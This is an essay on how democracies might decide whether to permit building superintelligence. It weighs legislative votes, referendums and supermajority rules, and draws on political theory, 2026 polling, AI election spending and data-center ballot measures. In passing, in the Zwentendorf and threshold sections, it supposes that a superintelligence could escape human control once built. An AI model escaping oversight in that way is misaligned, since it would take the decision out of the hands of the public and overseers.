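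The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* associates the delegate view most strongly with James Madison, who warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". Requiring representatives to follow their constituents' wishes protects the public from foolish or corrupt members. But it is little help when constituents have no opinion, or have formed one without seeing the evidence.

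Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) describes two formal features of representation. Authorization is how someone gains the power to act for others, usually by winning an election. Accountability is how constituents can punish a representative afterwards, usually at the next election. Neither sets a standard for the representative's conduct between elections, so a fairly elected legislator would satisfy both however she voted on superintelligence. Pitkin therefore added that representatives must serve their constituents' interests and remain responsive to their wishes. They may sometimes go against those wishes, but they owe a good explanation when they do.

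Electoral accountability is particularly weak when legislators vote on superintelligence. A member who votes to allow it need not fear losing her seat over the worst outcome, because that outcome would also end elections.

Jane Mansbridge argues that voters should rely less on punishing representatives and more on choosing ones who already share their aims. These representatives must still explain their decisions and, ideally, answer questions about them. Andrew Rehfeld splits the old distinction between trustees and delegates into three questions: whether members aim at the good of everyone or of one group, whose judgment they rely on, and how much they respond to the threat of losing office. A member could therefore aim at the national good while relying on her constituents' judgment.

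### Can a majority consent for everyone?

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a government may not tax people without their consent. But he counted the majority's consent, given directly or through representatives, as each person's own. In his view, people who form a political society agree to let the majority decide, and people who later live under its laws consent tacitly.

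David Hume objected in 1748 that a poor man who cannot afford to leave his country has not agreed to its government by staying. He compared him to a man carried onto a ship asleep, who does not accept the captain's authority just because he doesn't jump into the sea. People who voted for the losing side, or did not vote, have an even stronger case that they did not consent to a particular decision. At the 2024 British election, Labour won 63% of the seats with 34% of the vote on a turnout of about 60%, so only about a fifth of registered voters had chosen the party that could then pass almost any law.

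Locke also thought that nobody has a right to destroy their own life, so nobody can give a legislature arbitrary power over it. A follower of Locke could argue that no majority may consent to building a superintelligence that carries a serious risk of killing everyone. Legislatures may permit some risk to life, as they do with airports and dams, so the strength of this argument depends on how dangerous the system is.

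Other philosophers give up the claim that everyone has consented. Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano argue that people who disagree still need common decisions, and that a procedure giving each person an equal say treats them fairly. The losers then have a reason to accept a result they never agreed to. David Estlund replies that tossing a coin is fair too, so a legitimate procedure must also tend to produce better decisions than chance.

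This is a better defence of an authorization vote than Locke's because it does not depend on treating opponents as having consented. But people who lose a vote usually accept the result partly because they can try again, and they may be unable to do so once a superintelligence exists.

### Does winning an election give a mandate?

Politicians often say an election victory gives them a mandate for their programme. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1990 that votes show which candidate people chose but not why. In the invented example below, 100 voters choose between Party A, which would allow superintelligence, and Party B, which would not. Each person votes for the party they agree with on most issues.

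| Number of voters | Agree on superintelligence with | Agree on taxes with | Agree on immigration with | Vote for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | B | B | B | B |
| 20 | B | A | A | A |
| 20 | A | B | A | A |
| 20 | A | A | B | A |

A party that would allow superintelligence can win an election by 60 votes to 40 even though 60 of the 100 voters oppose allowing it, and most voters also disagree with the party on taxes and immigration. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. If superintelligence had not come up in the campaign, the result would be even weaker evidence of what voters think about it.

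AI came up in the American elections of November 2026, mostly in connection with data centers and jobs. A poll the month before found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and that few trusted either party to manage it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The Congress that meets in January might claim a weak mandate for caution, but it has no mandate to authorize superintelligence.

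### What do voters say they want?

Polls can fill some of the gap, but their results depend heavily on the alternatives offered. In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over a superintelligence (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026). The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full questions from a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September survey of adults.

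| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | Whether companies should build superintelligent AI, defined as "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% opposed |
| AI Policy Institute | Whether companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans", at least "until they can demonstrate they can control them" | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban "for the time being" on systems "more powerful than those currently in existence", or no regulation | 63% chose the ban, 17% no regulation |
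| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or mandatory safety measures | 21% chose the ban, 66% safety measures |
| Quinnipiac | What US companies should do, with four options including "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% chose to stop, 47% to slow down |

Support for the same ban on all models stronger than today's fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative became mandatory safety measures. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reasonably concludes that many supporters of the ban were objecting to a lack of rules. The ban was also much broader than a ban on superintelligence.

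These surveys, like the poll that the Future of Life Institute published with its Statement, are better evidence that people want to wait than of what they would accept later. In that earlier poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. When asked who should decide, respondents most often chose international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations, with AI companies fourth. A legislature that wanted to decide would therefore have to persuade people that it was the right body to do so.

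### Do legislators know and follow opinion?

In *Constituency Influence in Congress* (1963), Warren Miller and Donald Stokes compared House members' votes with public opinion in 116 districts around the 1958 election. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlation was about 0.6 on civil rights, 0.3 on social welfare and close to zero on foreign affairs, where members relied more on the President's administration. Miller and Stokes interviewed few voters in each district, and later researchers argued that this made the correlations look weaker than they were.

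Superintelligence probably resembles foreign affairs more than civil rights, because it is technical, involves rivalry with other countries and depends on information that the government and a few companies hold.

Members also misjudge what their constituents think. *What Politicians Believe About Their Constituents* (Broockman and Skovron, 2013) surveyed nearly 2,000 candidates for state legislatures and found that actual district opinion explained only a modest share of the differences in how candidates perceived it. According to Good Authority, a political science website, conservative politicians overestimated how conservative their districts were by more than 20 percentage points, and campaigning did not correct the error. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018), which covered 3,765 politicians and nine issues, found that politicians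 in both parties overestimated their constituents' conservatism.

*Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative* (Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the 866 representatives interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland also thought voters were more conservative than they are. But research discussed in an interview by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, gave less support to a general bias of this kind, and found instead that political elites tend to assume the public agrees with them.

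That finding is more useful for superintelligence, which does not divide Americans along party lines. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted proof of control first. A member who favours building superintelligence might sincerely but wrongly believe that her district does too.

Legislators can represent their constituents better when they know what those constituents want. In a 2008 experiment in New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave randomly chosen state legislators the results of a poll in their own districts on a spending proposal. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished. A superintelligence statute could fund an independent poll in every district before the vote, with the questions published in advance.

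### When would ignoring opinion be better?

Officials make a mistake if they follow public opinion that they know is wrong. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* (2004) models an official who knows which of two actions is better for the public. Voters know only which one seems more likely to be right, and they cannot tell which officials share their interests. In the simplest version, voters also cannot see the results before the next election, so they re-elect an official who takes the popular action and remove one who does not.

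Suppose taking her preferred action is worth *G* to the official, and a term in office is worth a further *R*. If she defies opinion, she gets *G* now and loses her seat. If she follows it, she gives up *G* now but gets *G* + *R* in her next term, when she no longer has to please voters. She values that future term at only a fraction β of its full worth, so she follows opinion against her own preference when:

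β(*G* + *R*) > *G*

With *G* = 10 and β = 0.8, an official who values office at 5 will pander, because 0.8 × (10 + 5) = 12, which is more than 10. An official who values it at 1 will not, because 0.8 × (10 + 1) = 8.8, which is less than 10.

When all officials pander to popular opinion, the public gets no benefit from their knowledge. An official who never faces re-election, such as a judge, then serves the public better if she is more likely to share its interests than popular opinion is to be right. Maskin and Tirole concluded that insulating officials from elections suits technical decisions whose results appear slowly.

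That seems to describe superintelligence, but the model treats both mistakes as equally bad. Suppose wrongly building a superintelligence causes 100 units of harm, wrongly waiting causes 1, and the popular answer, "no", has a 60% chance of being right. Always refusing then causes 0.4 units of harm on average. In the model, an insulated official who does not share the public's interests always chooses wrongly, which causes an average of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 1 = 60.4 units. Insulation is therefore better only if the chance of getting such an official is below 0.4 ÷ 60.4, or about 0.7%. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 40%.

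These numbers are invented, and few officials would be wrong every time. But they show why pandering to a cautious public is a smaller problem than pandering to a reckless one. They are also a reason not to hold the vote between an American election and the following January, when members who have lost or are retiring can still vote. A statute could forbid holding it in that period.

### The member who has seen secret evidence

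Suppose 58% of a member of Congress's constituents oppose superintelligence, the same share as nationally. At a classified briefing, officials tell her that tests show a company can control its system and that a Chinese rival is close behind. She then publicly supports building superintelligence.

A delegate would vote no and a trustee would vote yes. But Burke's argument for trusting the representative's judgment is weaker here, because he had in mind members who heard both sides in a debate. Officials who want a yes may have chosen the evidence for this briefing, as happened before the Iraq war. She also cannot give her constituents the explanation that Pitkin and Mansbridge expect, because the reasons are secret.

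We can use Rehfeld's distinctions to divide the question in two. Judging whether the tests are convincing takes expertise, and the representative's constituents have not seen them. How much risk to accept in return for cures or an advantage over China is a question of values, and a briefing gives her no special authority on it. She could argue that most voters object only until companies prove they can control superintelligence, and that the company has now proved it. That argument would be fair if outsiders could check the proof.

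She should probably vote no until the government publishes enough evidence for her to defend a yes vote in her district. If her constituents had wanted superintelligence and the briefing had turned her against it, she could be more confident in voting no, because Congress could take up the question again later.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies that want permission can also try to influence who votes on it. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The larger network of these super PACs, Leading the Future, wants light regulation. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to *What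 AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the industry aims to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic barred the use of its donations for elections, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Both donors support safety rules, but they also have a stake in how Congress votes, because Anthropic might one day ask it for permission to build superintelligence.

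The two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for the House. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed an opponent without gaining an obvious ally. Its largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican in South Carolina, who lost in November to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline". Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

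Election spending may influence legislators even when the candidates it supports lose. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that similar cryptocurrency groups get much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of them, and that their losses have reduced this fear. The main cryptocurrency network backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. Such spending rarely changes who wins, but it may buy goodwill. In a 2016 study by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, senior congressional officials were three to four times as likely to attend a meeting when they knew that the people asking were donors.

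Nobody has yet shown that political spending by the AI industry changed a vote in Congress, and the members elected in November have not taken their seats. An effect might also be invisible, for example if a committee chair quietly declined to schedule a bill. A statute could bar any company seeking authorization from contributing to campaigns, much as federal law bars government contractors. The Supreme Court's protection of independent election spending would make a wider ban difficult.

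### Free votes, manifestos and published reasons

A free vote, like the one on mitochondrial donation in 2015, makes it more plausible that members used their own judgment. It also stops a government from turning a narrow majority within its own party into a decision for the whole country. But voters usually choose between parties, and after a free vote they may not know whom to blame. Party leaders and donors can also still apply pressure privately. A free vote is therefore better evidence that members acted as honest trustees than that the public agreed.

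A manifesto commitment gives a later vote a stronger claim to public consent, because voters can see the commitment before they choose. By convention, Britain's House of Lords also does not reject a bill that the governing party promised in its manifesto. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models but did not mention superintelligence, so it gives the government no mandate to permit building it. A useful commitment would state the conditions for approval, such as which tests a system must pass and who would run them. Even then, a party can win while most people reject the promise, as the example of the 100 voters shows.

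Published reasons are the most useful of the three, because they let constituents judge a member's decision before it takes effect. The statute could require each member to publish a short explanation some weeks before voting, covering the evidence on safety, opinion in the district and any money received from AI companies or their executives. Members who disagreed with their constituents would have to say why. Many members would probably copy their explanation from their party or a lobbyist, so the statute should also require them to answer questions in public in their districts.

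## How does a legislative vote compare with a referendum?

A referendum would let voters decide whether anyone may build superintelligence, so legislators would not have to guess what the public wants. Some referendums bind the government, while others are advisory and leave the decision to the legislature. Britain's Parliament can call either kind by passing an Act. The US Constitution has no procedure for a national referendum, although about half the states let citizens collect signatures to propose a law or challenge one the legislature has passed.

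### How can the two give opposite answers?

Suppose a country has five districts of 100 voters, and each representative votes as most of her district wishes.

| Districts | Voters for allowing superintelligence | Voters against | Representatives' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 51 in each | 49 in each | 3 for |
| 4 and 5 | 10 in each | 90 in each | 2 against |
| Total | 173 | 327 | 3 to 2 for |

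The legislature permits superintelligence, though only 173 of the 500 voters (34.6%) agree. Voters would reject it by almost two to one in a referendum. Every representative votes as most of her constituents wish, but the opponents lose because so many of them live in the same two districts, where most of their votes make no difference. With hundreds of districts, a majority of representatives could permit superintelligence even if just over a quarter of voters agreed.

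Public opinion on superintelligence is probably spread fairly evenly across districts, since Democrats and Republicans give similar answers in polls. So if a legislature departs from public opinion, the more likely reason is that its members disagree with their own districts.

### How often do legislators and voters disagree?

In some US states, voters who dislike a new law can force a referendum on it, so legislators and their constituents vote on the same text. In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, the economist John Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 legislators' votes on 33 such laws in ten states with the referendum results in their districts. Legislators voted with the majority of their district 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure is probably higher for ordinary laws, which voters don't challenge.

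Matsusaka's 2024 draft covered 32 of these laws, 18 of which voters repealed. When a legislator's ideology conflicted with the district's opinion, the legislator followed the district only 28% of the time. Legislators in closely fought districts followed it no more often. In 2000, for example, Alaska's legislature let hunters use aircraft to hunt wolves, less than four years after the state's voters had banned the practice. The legislators can hardly have misread public opinion, and voters repealed the law that November.

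Direct votes might bring policy closer to what people want, but researchers disagree about how much they do. Matsusaka (2010), in *Popular Control of Public Policy*, examined ten issues, including the death penalty and same-sex marriage, in all 50 states. State policy matched majority opinion 59% of the time overall, 63.9% in states with initiatives and 54.1% in states without them. After adjusting for other differences between the states, Matsusaka estimated the gap at 18 to 19 percentage points.

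Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips used a similar method and found no significant effect. Matsusaka suspects that controlling for term limits hid the effect, because most states with term limits had adopted them by initiative. But term limits also account for a good part of Matsusaka's own result, which relied on opinion estimated from a state's general ideology in about a third of cases. *Direct Democracy Doesn't Change How Public Opinion and Policy Align in States* summarises another study, which used a broad measure of how liberal each state's public is and found no fundamental difference. Matsusaka replies to studies of this type that policy can vary with opinion and still be far from what most people want. Matsusaka (2025) supports this with the referendum data, but the reply does not address Lax and Phillips's finding, because they also compared policies with majority opinion.

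Initiatives probably bring policy somewhat closer to opinion on well-known social issues. But none of the ten issues was as technical as superintelligence, and many voters don't yet have a firm view on it.

### Wording, bargaining and blame

| | Vote in the legislature | Referendum |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The government, party leaders or an earlier statute | The legislature, or citizens with enough signatures |
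| Can anyone amend it? | Usually yes for a bill, often no for a resolution | Not once the campaign has begun |
| Information and time | Hearings, staff and secret briefings, but sometimes a very short debate | Months of public campaigning, but little time from each voter |
| Minorities | Can bargain for changes | Can only try to persuade the majority |
| Accountability | Members vote on the record and can lose their seats | Voters choose in secret and answer to nobody |
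| Reversal | A later majority can repeal the decision | Another referendum is often necessary, in law or in practice |

Whoever writes a referendum question has a lot of influence over the result. Before Britain's vote on the European Union, the Electoral Commission objected that the draft question mentioned only remaining a member, and Parliament added the option to leave. A fair question on superintelligence would be harder to write, because support for a ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll depended heavily on the alternative offered, and a two-option referendum could include only one alternative.

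Minorities can do badly in direct votes. In 1958 the Swiss parliament agreed to let women vote in national elections, but two-thirds of the men who voted in the 1959 referendum rejected this, and women didn't get the vote until 1971. Matsusaka acknowledged in 2010 that following the majority can be wrong when a minority cares much more about the outcome. Someone with a fatal illness might want superintelligence far more than most opponents want to stop it, but a referendum would give each of them one vote. Legislators could look for a compromise, such as an exception for narrow medical systems. However, AI companies are also a small group with strong preferences, and they are much better than patients at bargaining with legislators.

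Referendum results tend to be harder to undo than legislative votes. In states where voters can amend the constitution by initiative, the legislature cannot change such an amendment without another popular vote, so people who want a lasting ban on superintelligence might prefer a referendum. If voters approved superintelligence and later regretted it, it might be too late for either a second referendum or a repeal to help.

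### Are millions of voters wiser than a few hundred?

The French mathematician Condorcet gave a reason to think so in 1785. Suppose the question has a right answer and each of *n* voters, an odd number, has the same probability *p* of choosing it, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is then:

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

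Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*. By Condorcet's jury theorem, as the group grows, *P* approaches 1 if *p* is above one half and 0 if *p* is below one half.

| Number of voters | Majority is right if *p* = 0.51 | Majority is right if *p* = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 651, about the size of the House of Commons | About 70% | About 30% |
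| 10,001 | About 98% | About 2% |

Legislators may know more than the average voter. If each of 651 members had a 0.55 probability of being right, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. But a national electorate has tens of millions of members, so its majority would almost always be right if each voter's probability were 0.51, and almost always wrong if it were 0.49. Nobody knows whether voters would be more likely to be right than wrong about whether a developer can control its superintelligence.

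The theorem also fails when voters share information, because they then tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,001 voters follow a published safety report that has a 70% chance of being right, and the other 9,001 judge independently with *p* = 0.51. The independent voters give the right answer an average lead of only about 180 votes, so when the report is wrong, the 1,000 who follow it give the wrong answer a majority. The majority is then right about 70% of the time, compared with 98% when all 10,001 voters judge independently.

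In a real referendum, far more than a tenth of voters would rely on the same few tests and news reports. Legislators share sources too, and many follow their party leaders, so 651 members may make only a handful of independent judgments. Paying for several independent teams to test the system would therefore improve either kind of vote more than adding voters would. Better testing would not settle how much risk is worth taking, because that question may have no right answer.

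### Can voters decide well with few facts?

Most people will never read a safety report, but they may not need to if they know who supports each side. In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated initiatives to reform insurance. Only one passed, and the insurance industry had campaigned against it. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed the voters and found that those who knew little about the details, but knew what the industry wanted, voted much like those who were well informed.

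Critics reply that Lupia's survey may have tested the wrong kind of knowledge. Well-informed voters are also a doubtful standard, because knowing more facts about a measure does not always help people vote in line with their preferences. The legal scholar Kang (2003) agrees that such cues matter but argues that referendums offer too few of them. In ordinary elections, the ballot usually shows each candidate's party, from which even an inattentive voter can learn a good deal.

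Cues from industry would be less reliable for superintelligence than they were for insurance. One company might support a yes vote because it wants to build the system, while a rival might oppose it only to gain time to catch up. Independent scientists would be a better guide if they mostly agreed. If the referendum were held only after they had reached the consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for, voters would have a cue they could reasonably follow.

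### What Brexit showed about combining the two

On 23 June 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the European Union, although about three-quarters of MPs had wanted to stay. The political scientist Chris Hanretty estimated that Leave had a majority in more than 60% of constituencies, so if MPs had voted the way their constituencies did, Leave would have won by a wider margin in Parliament than it did among the public.

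After the 2016 referendum, the British government planned to give formal notice of withdrawal from the European Union without asking Parliament. Gina Miller, an investment manager, challenged this, and in January 2017 the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to three that ministers needed an Act of Parliament. The court reasoned that leaving would change domestic law and remove rights that Parliament had granted, and that the Act that set up the referendum did not say what should follow from the result. Parliament could have given the result legal force, as it did for the 2011 referendum on a new voting system, where the Act required ministers to introduce the system if voters approved it.

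The UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU was advisory, but the result still put strong political pressure on MPs. They backed the bill to give notice of withdrawal by 498 votes to 114 at its main Commons debate, although most of them had campaigned against leaving. An advisory referendum in favour of building superintelligence could put legislators under similar pressure to approve it, even if researchers found a serious flaw in the system after the referendum.

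British voters had chosen to leave the European Union without choosing the terms, and Parliament could not agree on them. Between January and March 2019, MPs rejected the government's withdrawal agreement three times, first by 432 votes to 202. They also voted on alternatives, including a closer trading relationship and another referendum, but none won a majority. Britain left on 31 January 2020, after an election gave a new prime minister a large majority.

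A referendum that asked only "Should Britain allow superintelligence?" would be incomplete, because voters would need to know which system they were approving, who would control it and which tests it had passed. A person might support a system that several governments control jointly but oppose one that belongs to a single company. Somebody therefore has to settle the terms before the referendum, and a legislature is better equipped to do that than a campaign.

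### The data center votes of November 2026

Americans have already voted directly on the data centers that AI needs. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where roughly three-quarters of voters rejected new limits on large industrial projects. *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a higher figure of 45 measures, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts thirteen states.

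The measures differed in legal force. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and ten Ohio cities and villages also amended theirs. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% of voters opposed data centers, but the vote was only advisory, as Isabel Miller (2026) reports in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*.

Janesville, Wisconsin, now requires something close to a public authorization vote. Voters must approve any plan worth more than $450 million for a former General Motors site before the city can approve it. Schulz (2026), in *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*, reports that 62.82% of voters supported the rule. Business groups objected that the uncertainty would drive investors elsewhere and could also block housing and factories. That objection is fair for a rule that covers every large project on a site, but a rule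 limited to superintelligence would avoid most of the problem.

Citizens started more than half of the data center ballot measures, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). This is an advantage of initiatives, because local officials had often negotiated with developers before residents knew about a project. But officials can sometimes avoid a vote. Residents of Mason, Michigan, petitioned for a referendum on a data center ordinance they considered inadequate (Ballotpedia, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). The council repealed the ordinance instead, and the mayor said it could pass the same one again at its next meeting.

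None of these measures was about whether anyone should build superintelligence. Voters talked mostly about electricity bills, pollution and being shut out of decisions. Someone could support superintelligence but not want a noisy building nearby, or welcome the tax revenue from a data center but fear what a company might train in it. Data centers also run ordinary services such as video streaming. A town's refusal does not stop a company from building in the next county or using chips it already has.

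People usually petition for a vote where they already oppose a project, so the towns are not a representative sample of the country either. The NBC News exit poll is better evidence of national opinion. It found that 76% of voters would oppose a new data center in their community, but its question was also about local development. The votes do show that ordinary people will turn out to restrict AI infrastructure when they get the chance, and legislators considering superintelligence will probably notice.

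### Which should come first?

Switzerland usually lets its parliament decide first. If 50,000 citizens sign a petition within 100 days of a new law's publication, the law goes to a referendum. The same rule applies to nuclear sites. The government grants a general licence for a specific plant or waste repository, parliament must approve it, and opponents can then force a national vote. Voters therefore judge a specific project whose conditions are already set.

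This order would suit superintelligence well. The legislature would hear the evidence, set the terms and vote, and its permission would take effect only if voters confirmed it in a referendum. In the example of the five districts, the referendum would have stopped a project that most people opposed. The statute should make the referendum automatic, as in Janesville, so that it does not depend on volunteers collecting enough signatures in time.

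Adding a referendum to a legislative vote gives less protection than it seems to if legislators and voters rely on the same evidence. Suppose the legislature and the public each had a 30% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system. Both would approve it 9% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but this could rise to nearly 30% if both trusted the same flawed report. Legislators might also examine the system less carefully if they expected voters to make the final decision.

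The confirming vote must come before anyone builds the system. Austria held its referendum on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant in 1978, after the plant was finished, and 50.5% voted against opening it. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor. Austria could leave the plant switched off, but a finished superintelligence might already have escaped by the time people voted.

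An advisory referendum before the legislature votes is riskier, as Brexit showed, because voters may approve a general idea and legislators may then feel bound to accept a particular version of it. It is more useful as a way for voters to refuse. If most of them opposed building superintelligence on any terms, the legislature could leave the ban in place and avoid the expense of a safety review.

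Combining the two votes would be hardest in the United States. Congress would have to pay the states to run a national ballot, and someone would probably challenge a law that took effect only if voters approved it. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), a distant precedent, the Supreme Court upheld a law that applied federal tobacco inspection to a market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted agreed. Congress could argue that it was likewise setting a condition on its own law. But no court has ruled on a condition involving the whole electorate, so the statute should keep the ban in force if judges strike down the referendum.

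## Should an irreversible decision need more than one simple majority?

A referendum would require voters, as well as the legislature, to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A statute could instead require the legislature to approve by a supermajority, such as two-thirds, or to vote yes twice. Either rule can block something that most members want, so it needs a better justification than the importance of the subject.

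### Why simple majority is the usual rule

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions:

- Every member's vote has the same weight.
- The rule treats both options alike, so if all members switched sides, the result would switch too.
- One member who changes sides can break a tie.
- The rule gives a result, even if only a tie, however people vote.

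In *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, Goodin and List extended May's theorem to choices among several options. If each person casts a single vote, the only rule that meets May's conditions is plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins.

A two-thirds rule breaks the condition that both options get the same treatment. In a chamber of 100, a vote of 60 to 40 for superintelligence would leave the ban in place, so the 40 opponents would win. If all 100 members switched sides, the ban would still stay, and the 40 supporters would lose.

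Requiring more than one simple majority gives the ban an advantage, so anyone who wants that rule has to explain why the ban deserves it. The best reason is that a legislature can later correct a mistaken refusal but perhaps not a mistaken approval.

We can estimate how big the advantage should be by treating votes as evidence. Suppose wrongly approving a system is 100 times as bad as wrongly refusing it, the system is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and each member independently judges correctly with probability 0.55. Each extra yes vote then multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 0.55 ÷ 0.45. Approval makes sense only if the yes side's lead, *m*, satisfies:

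(0.55 ÷ 0.45)ᵐ > 100

The smallest lead that works is 23 votes. If everyone votes, that means 229 to 206 in the US House, or less than 53%, and 62 to 38 in the Senate, where the lead must be an even number and so rises to 24. On these assumptions, a two-thirds rule would be far stricter than necessary in a large chamber.

But if members follow their party leaders and the chamber makes only ten independent judgments, even a unanimous vote raises the odds of safety to only about 7 to 1, so no threshold would be high enough.

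### The cost of losing and the cost of agreeing

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treat the choice of a voting rule as a trade-off. One side is the harm a person can expect from being outvoted. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they argue that this harm falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero at unanimity, because nobody would consent to being harmed.

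*The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter, gives the example of a driller with more modern equipment than most of his neighbours. Their drilling costs him money, so he may want the group to limit it. But if a simple majority sets the quotas, the neighbours could choose ones that suit their older equipment, so only a veto would fully protect him.

Reaching agreement also takes time and bargaining, and both grow with the number of people who must agree. *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if these were the only concern. The best rule minimizes the total burden from harm, time and bargaining. The invented figures below compare an ordinary decision with one that could do ten times as much harm.

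| Share who must agree | Cost of reaching agreement | Expected harm from losing, ordinary decision | Total | Expected harm from losing, dangerous decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 10 | 30 | **40** | 300 | 310 |
| 67% | 25 | 20 | 45 | 200 | 225 |
| 90% | 80 | 5 | 85 | 50 | **130** |
| 100% | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

A simple majority works best for an ordinary decision, and a 90% rule works best for a dangerous one. Requiring unanimity is too demanding in both cases, because any single member could withhold their vote until they were given a favour.

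The political scientist Douglas Rae showed in 1969 that simple majority gives a person the best chance of getting her way if she minds a blocked proposal as much as an unwanted one and cannot predict which side she will be on. Someone who hopes that superintelligence will cure her disease might well mind a refusal as much as an unwanted approval. The case for a higher threshold therefore depends on wrong approvals being much worse than wrong refusals. That is plausible for a system that could escape human control, but not for most technologies.

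### What is waiting worth?

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. A developer who waits can still build later, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. Waiting therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, even for someone who does not mind taking risks. According to the OECD, this value arises only when a decision involves uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn more.

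Suppose building superintelligence now has a 90% chance of gaining 100 units and a 10% chance of losing 800. Waiting costs 20.

| Choice | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 | 10 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, and build only if it is safe | 0.9 × 100 − 20 | 70 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and build anyway | 10 − 20 | −10 |
| Never build | | 0 |

A legislature that compared only building now (10) with never building (0) would approve building now, even though waiting for the answer is better than both.

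Real tests would fall somewhere between perfect and useless. If a test never raises a false alarm and detects a dangerous system with probability *d*, waiting yields −10 + 80*d* on average, which beats building now if *d* is above 0.25. Under these assumptions, a test that misses just under three-quarters of dangerous systems is still worth waiting for.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". If people could discover the dangers of superintelligence only by building it, waiting would teach them nothing about those dangers. They can probably learn much from weaker systems and from better ways of inspecting them, so a ban should leave that research legal. A pause on all advanced AI, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, might stop some of the research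 that makes waiting worthwhile.

Option value is a reason to wait for evidence, but a supermajority rule does not itself produce evidence. If a two-thirds rule blocked approval for ten years while nobody ran better tests, the country would bear the drawbacks of the delay without learning anything from it.

### Would voting twice help?

If the law requires two yes votes and each vote has a 20% chance of being wrong, whether the system is safe or dangerous, the benefit of the second vote depends on how often it repeats the first one's mistake. The same is true of a referendum held after a legislative vote.

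| | One vote | Two votes, independent errors | Two votes, the second copies the first half the time | Two votes, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a dangerous system | 20% | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Refuses a safe system | 20% | 36% | 28% | 20% |

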